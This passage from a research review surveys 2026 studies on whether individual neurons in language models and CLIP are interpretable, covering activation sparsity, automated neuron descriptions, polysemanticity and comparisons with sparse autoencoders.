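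The companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. The team removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen groups, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, which the team tested in three ways:

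- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- The team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- New texts written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

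The first result is the weakest, because random negatives inflate such scores. The repair test is more demanding, since the simulated activations have to work inside the model. These results mainly concern strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues find have most of the influence on the model. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, repeated the removal test on 23 open models. It fixed the rise in error at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons to explain per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

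The reply also found that the share in the model Goodfire tested rises from about 8 to 18 percent when the test includes a group of always-active neurons that the original test had left alone. With a different way of ranking the neurons, 12 percent were enough. These results concern only sparsity, not whether 90 percent of neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

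Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. An automatic description of its inputs does not mention "John".

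In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons for practical tasks without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

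The earlier comparisons by Fereidouni and colleagues and by Pach and colleagues favoured SAEs, but neither study limited the comparison to strong activations or examined what the neurons contribute to the output. A fair comparison would apply the same test to neurons, trained latents and random latents from the same model, with the same rule for weak activations.

The neurons to compare with the "smile" latent, latent 3552, are those inside CLIP's image encoder, because the 768 numbers the SAE receives are the encoder's final output. If one of those neurons recognised smiles as well as the latent does, CLIP would still have a smile detector, but finding it would not have required an SAE.
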